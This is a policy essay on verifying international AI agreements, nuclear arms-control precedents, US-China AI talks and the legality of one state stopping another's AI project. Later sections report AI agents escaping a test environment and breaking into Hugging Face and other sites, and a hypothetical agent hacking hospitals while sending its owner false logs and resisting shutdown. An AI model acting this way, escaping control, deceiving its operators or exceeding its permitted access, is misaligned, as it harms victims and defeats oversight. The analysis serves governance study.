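Verification researchers have mostly looked for ways to check how a developer uses its chips without exposing its secrets. In a 2023 paper titled *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
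2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the saved records match the transcript.
4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Random checks make monitoring more practical because inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of a country's registered chips for a banned project. If inspectors examine 300 registered chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one used for the project. If the project uses only 0.1 percent of the chips, they would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. But inspecting registered chips won't reveal a project that uses only unregistered ones.

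The inspectors could also re-run part of the training to check that the transcript is accurate. Repeating 1 percent of a run that cost $1 billion in computing would cost about $10 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different machines, and a developer might hide small changes among those differences.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, found that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against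 attempts to break them.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are and how big | In use | Small sites, and the purpose of any site |
| Inspectors and staff interviews | Chip numbers, records of use, research plans | Possible now, with consent | Inspectors might steal secrets |
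| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Early versions exist | What the chip is doing |
| Devices on network cables | Whether many chips are training one model | Needs development and testing | Tampering |
| Security features in chips | What each chip is doing | Some parts exist, but a full system is probably years away | Older chips lack them |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for confirming where its chips are. Limits on network traffic could also restrict training, because chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips running a finished model for customers. Devices on network cables that capped the traffic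 between groups of chips could make training very slow while still allowing customer use, although methods like DiLoCo weaken this barrier by reducing the data that chips must exchange during training.

China has reason to distrust monitoring equipment designed in the United States. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The two countries could design the equipment together, and each could take apart randomly chosen samples, but that would add years to the work.

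Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued in 2024 that many of the ideal technical methods for verifying an agreement were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections, could often replace them. A government that badly wanted an agreement could therefore start before those methods were ready, if it let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

Few governments like to let rivals monitor them. In a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained that monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating can also reveal enough to help an attacker. If a country can't let a rival check its compliance without exposing itself to attack, it may prefer no agreement. This problem is acute for AI. A list of every large data centre would help saboteurs as much as inspectors, and a careless inspection could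 let a rival copy an AI model. Monitoring methods that confirm a few facts and conceal the rest are therefore more valuable than methods that collect as much information as possible.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed before any inspections began. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. The officials and scientists behind the original version thought inspection alone would not work, because countries that kept their own plants would always be tempted to cheat. Baruch added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it.

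The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan was never adopted. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan, but this one would have required him to open his country to inspectors while the United States held the world's only nuclear weapons. China could raise the same objection if the United States asked it to stop first, or to accept inspectors while American labs kept advancing.

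Later treaties at first relied on what each side could already see. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, were checked by satellite, and each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Inspectors on the ground came much later. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors watched the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk, first under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. A similar arrangement would make sense at a chip factory.

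The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to visit only after arriving in the country, and then chose a missile to inspect. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and measure computation without reading the model's weights. But a missile normally stays in its silo, while a lab can copy a model to another continent in minutes. Occasional visits would be enough to count hardware, but governments would need continuous monitoring to check what the hardware was doing.

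New START also shows how verification can lapse while limits formally remain. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Days before it expired, President Trump promised to "do a better agreement" that would include China (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). China is reluctant because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). China also trails in AI, and a freeze would keep it behind. But a freeze would also stop the gap from growing, which could matter more to a government that feared an intelligence explosion.

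The Non-Proliferation Treaty has proved more durable. Its last three review conferences ended without consensus, most recently in May 2026, but the treaty has had no expiry date since 1995 and international inspectors can continue their work. The danger from AI might last for decades, so an agreement that lapsed after a few years would be a poor fit.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but they missed its secret effort to build a bomb. The inspectors later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept those powers. Governments relying on a register of AI chips would face the same danger, so they would need some way to search for unregistered clusters of chips.

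The worst precedent is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which contained no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Research on AI algorithms is more like biological research than missile development, because small teams can do it in ordinary buildings and most of it has harmless uses. Governments could probably verify a limit on large computing projects well enough to deter cheating, but they should have much less confidence in a ban on research.

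### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In autumn 2026 the two governments set up a new dialogue, though neither has offered to let the other inspect anything. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, Bessent wanted to discuss runaway AI agents and attacks by groups that no state controls. Asked about the Hugging Face attack, he blamed OpenAI's management and said that labs could slow their development at any time, so he evidently saw slowing down as a decision for companies.

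Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official versions of the agreement. The Chinese version calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the American one calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name could easily mislead readers into thinking that the two countries had begun negotiating over superintelligence.

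Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could still be useful, because a prompt and believable explanation might stop Beijing from treating a break-in by an American model as a state attack. But the US government could give that explanation only if it knew what its companies' models were doing.

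The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported beforehand that the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover the alert channel and methods of testing models. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. There seems to be no public account of a separate formal session or of any testing methods the two sides exchanged, though officials may have met privately.

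The main known result on AI was an agreement between Trump and Xi themselves. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. He said competition over AI would not affect this. AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" but does not name them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

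It goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" has no public definition, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended. Requiring a human to decide also does not ensure that the human has reliable information. Human officers nearly acted on the false report about a Chinese ship earlier in the year.

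The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI. A country could follow it and still build superintelligence, train ever larger models and automate all its AI research. A misaligned superintelligence could start a military operation without anyone's permission. None of the steps announced in September or November limits chips, training or automated research, and none provides for inspection.

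*Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks* (Ulebor, 2026) reports that the three leaders made a separate promise at the Shenzhen summit, in a joint declaration, to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had said that a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to start expert dialogues would be a significant outcome. The declaration provides the commitment. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

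### Is this the start of arms control?

Erica Lonergan takes a middle position in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). She describes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary ways for rivals to share information and avoid accidental escalation. They would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, she writes, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

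Optimists can point out that nuclear diplomacy also began modestly. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a ban on most nuclear tests. The ban left out underground tests, partly because the two could not agree on inspections, but it was binding and has lasted. Officials could also learn to take runaway AI seriously by holding talks about it, and a shared fear of losing control is one of the few reasons for both countries to stop.

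The same history also supports the sceptics' case, because the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades after the hotline was set up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that a lead for American labs was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), backed the dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

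The sceptics more accurately describe what governments have done so far. Both countries have agreed to measures that require almost no sacrifice, and neither has given up a chip or a training run. The optimists' case depends on what governments might do next. The 1963 test ban was negotiated quickly, but that was after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet leaders. The Hugging Face attack has not yet had a comparable effect on either government.

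A signed limit with a number in it, such as a cap on computation that inspectors could check, would be the strongest evidence of a change. Smaller steps would come first:

- The two governments publish a list of incidents they must report, and one of them reports an embarrassing incident of its own.
- They notify each other before very large training runs, or exchange figures on their stocks of AI chips.
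- Each lets the other's experts try out monitoring equipment at one data centre.
- Each passes laws obliging private companies to admit inspectors.

The Caixin commentary, by Gilad Abiri, suggests the easier step of discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then impose the requirements at home without admitting foreign inspectors. These requirements might reduce accidents, but a rule about release would not cover a dangerous model that a lab kept for its own use.

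The choice of negotiators would also suggest whether governments are seeking binding limits. Treasury and trade officials have led the AI talks so far, which ties the subject to tariffs and chip sales. Negotiating such limits would require people who know how to inspect a data centre and people with authority over secret military projects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business appears to be import duties.

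## Who has the authority to stop another country's AI project?

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 allows either government to stop an AI project in the other's country. A government that did so anyway would want everyone to see it as enforcing a rule, because a country that believes it is the victim of aggression is more likely to hit back, and other countries are more likely to help it.

America's two wars against Iraq show how much outside opinion can matter. In 1991 the UN Security Council had authorised force to free Kuwait. More than 30 countries joined in, and foreign governments covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003, when the Council had not clearly authorised an invasion, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and the United States paid most of the bill. Iraq fought both times, so legitimacy did more to win over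 third countries than to make the target give in. Third countries would matter in a dispute over AI too, because an attacker that wanted to keep China from replacing a wrecked data centre would need help from chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, ask in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They write that a state may use force only if the target consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state is defending itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The ban on threats complicates MAIM, because a government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres might break the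 Charter by the threat alone.

Governments disagree about how early self-defence can begin. According to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, some states accept force against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, reject even that. The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming". A training run that might produce something dangerous next year would not meet that test. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's work on AI would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They had ordinary strategic competition in mind, but a runaway superintelligence would not fit the law any better, because no state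 would have decided to attack.

The Security Council can authorise force to keep the peace at a lower threshold than self-defence requires, as *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on cyber conflict, points out. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The Council could therefore authorise an attack on an AI project in a small country with no powerful allies, but not on one in the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

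Quiet sabotage is easier to defend legally than destruction, but a determined developer could also recover from it more easily. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force. Doing so could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Some governments also hold that any hostile intrusion into their networks violates their sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) traces the dispute over this view.

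Even in a war, not every data centre would be a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a site must contribute to military action, and that destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt should treat the site as civilian. It would be hard to justify attacking a cluster that is training a commercial model just because the model might someday have military uses.

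### Illegal but tolerated

Governments do not always react as lawyers say they should. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The recent attacks on Iran met a milder response, although Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the June 2025 strikes plainly broke the Charter because Iran was neither attacking nor about to attack. The US State Department's legal adviser defended the 2026 war as the continuation of an existing armed conflict, according to a report in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026).

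*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Just Security, 2026) reports that international lawyers broadly agreed the 2026 attack on Iran was illegal, yet Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the attack did not comply with the rules but called it justified. Spain opposed it, and China and Russia condemned it. Shany and Cohen compare this reaction to the one to the 1999 Kosovo war, which many governments considered illegal but legitimate.

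They attribute much of the leniency to Iran's own conduct, including the killing of thousands of protesters that January. That makes the war a poor precedent for attacking an AI project, since few governments see a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen as the work of an outlaw state. A reply, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), adds that the ban on force still serves the interests of most of the UN's 193 members. Iran also fired back despite Western sympathy for the attackers.

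### When a company's act counts as its government's

Most advanced AI belongs to private companies, so a victim would have to decide whether to blame the company or the country. The usual guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the United Nations General Assembly took note of. Under these articles, private conduct counts as a state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it.

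Courts require proof of a high degree of control before they hold a government responsible for a private group's actions on that basis. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for everything they did. A government must still not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states, and it can become responsible for a private act by endorsing it. The court held in 1980 that Iran had become responsible for the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran when its leaders approved it.

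### One data centre, four attackers

If hackers burned out 100,000 chips in a foreign training cluster, the attack could count as a use of force even if it killed nobody. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges was a use of force, and it did far less damage.

If a private company attacked another country's AI project, its staff would be criminals in both countries. The company could not claim self-defence, because the UN Charter gives that right to states. Its home government could disown the attack, but the target could reasonably blame that government if officials had known about the plan and done nothing, or had praised the attack afterwards. Critch warns that outsiders will distrust a lab with such plans, and this applies most of all to foreign governments.

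A state that used force to stop a rival's AI project would probably claim self-defence and fail to convince most lawyers. It could also plead necessity, which sometimes excuses a country that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn the oil that was fouling its coast, and no government protested. But necessity does not excuse aggression, and the case is a weak precedent for attacking a rival's most valuable machines because the tanker was an abandoned wreck.

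A coalition of thirty states has no more legal right to attack than a single state has, unless a country that has suffered an armed attack asks the others for help. The coalition's advantage is practical, because its members can refuse to sell replacement chips and the target will find it harder to portray the attack as one country's bid for dominance. That advantage would shrink if all the members were American allies and the United States was still building its own superintelligence.

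A treaty body has the best claim to this authority if the target country has signed the treaty. Its inspectors might simply switch off the chips under powers the country had granted. It is more doubtful that a country can agree in advance to a military attack on itself. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop war crimes or genocide. In December 2015 the union threatened to send 5,000 troops to Burundi under this power. Burundi refused to admit them, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month.

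A treaty body has no more authority over a country that never signed than any other coalition does, so Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty justifies its "Protective Actions" as self-defence. That label alone is unlikely to reassure anyone, because South Africa's apartheid government used almost the same phrase in 1980 to justify attacking rebels in Zambia.

### How far American labs answer to Washington

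A private lab's own government could stop it from acting alone, and in 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can intervene. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

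David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. But Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could find too. The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

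An executive order that same month set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute calls the Anthropic directive the kind of compulsory clearance that the order had ruled out. The Center for American Progress also considers the scheme voluntary in name only. By October the administration had still not published its framework. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

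The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

These powers make it harder for Washington to disown what a lab does. If an American model wrecked a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would remember that Washington had once shut down two American models in an evening. Legally, though, the power to withdraw a company's models does not make everything the company does an act of the United States.

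### When the company cannot help

The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and still controlled its models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines what would happen if neither were true. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, no federal or state official could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough.

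In the main example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false logs. The company that made the original model cannot switch the agent off. If the private firms involved did not act, officials would probably have to go to court. They would also have to find the right machines, and because running a model takes far less hardware than training one, the agent could be in many more places. If officials then cut the grid power, backup power might keep the agent running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connections in two recent events.

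Colgan and colleagues find that most policy proposals focus on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. They deliberately exclude threats to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They also admit that cutting the power would be useless against an agent that could quickly copy itself elsewhere.

The report covers only domestic authority, but its conclusion would also matter to other countries. If a runaway American AI system were attacking Chinese networks, the US government might want to stop it but act too slowly. The United States has long claimed a right to use force inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its soil, and it relied on that claim when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject the doctrine, but the United States would have little basis for objecting if China invoked it.

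### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face is the best available evidence of how officials treat an intrusion by a private lab's AI. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, reports in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs over the weekend of 18 July. The agents had escaped from their test environment about ten days earlier.

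Governments have responded through regulators and courts. They had few suitable laws, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the attack. It disclosed its agents' May hijacking of a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems only after outside researchers found out about it.

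Hugging Face's chief executive wanted a way to hold companies accountable but decided not to sue, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A public-interest group sued OpenAI instead, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, and California also sued OpenAI in November. In Congress, proposals described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would require companies to report incidents within seven days.

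No government seems to have treated the break-ins as an attack by the United States, even though one of the victims was German. This is only mildly reassuring, because the damage was limited, Hugging Face is an American company, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the agents had wrecked a Chinese training cluster, Beijing might have spent ten days, almost as long as the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis, deciding how to respond without knowing who had done it. It would then have had to rely on an American company's claim that it was an accident.

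### If extinction is near

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone soon may think these legal questions don't matter, since the UN Charter is no use if everyone is dead. This view has some support in an old legal idea. Nineteenth-century lawyers recognised a right of self-preservation that could override other obligations, and Shany and Cohen think governments may be reviving it for threats to their existence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use nuclear weapons.

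A country that attacks another's AI project could face retaliation even if it is right about the danger of superintelligence. The target decides whether to retaliate, and its government may not believe in the danger. That government might see only the destruction of its AI industry, and might also think its own survival was at stake.

Whether to seek agreement before attacking an AI project depends on how much time is left. Suppose an immediate attack has a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and an equally effective attack after a year of diplomacy has a 5 percent chance. If nuclear war is a fifth as bad as extinction, waiting reduces the expected harm from nuclear war by as much as a 5-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would. The attacker should therefore wait if the project has less than a 5 percent chance of killing everyone during that year, and attack at once if the chance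 is higher. On these invented figures, seeking agreement first makes sense if the danger is ten years away but not if it is expected next month.

A right to attack dangerous AI projects would belong to every country. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. If China bombed an American data centre, it could cite the same estimate in a letter to the Security Council to justify the attack.

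### Who would restrain the enforcer

An enforcer whose authority everyone accepted could still use it against projects that were not dangerous. The Anthropic case shows why people worry about this. In February, four months before the export order, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The administration may have had a good reason for the order, but it had not published its legal basis and the two sides disputed the facts, so outsiders could not check.

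Abuse, or even the suspicion of it, would weaken the enforcer's authority abroad. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026), a technology industry source said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off. An international enforcer would face similar distrust. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they expect the risk to be greater without it.

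Days before the June order, Amodei had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a proper procedure. An international enforcer with similar safeguards would publish its limits, show its evidence to an independent party and apply the same rules to its own members.

Such safeguards take time, which officials might not have in an emergency. Under American intelligence law, the attorney general can begin emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A law on AI shutdowns could work the same way, because officials can turn chips back on if a judge finds that they made a mistake. If a country has bombed the data centre, a later ruling can assign blame but cannot undo the damage.
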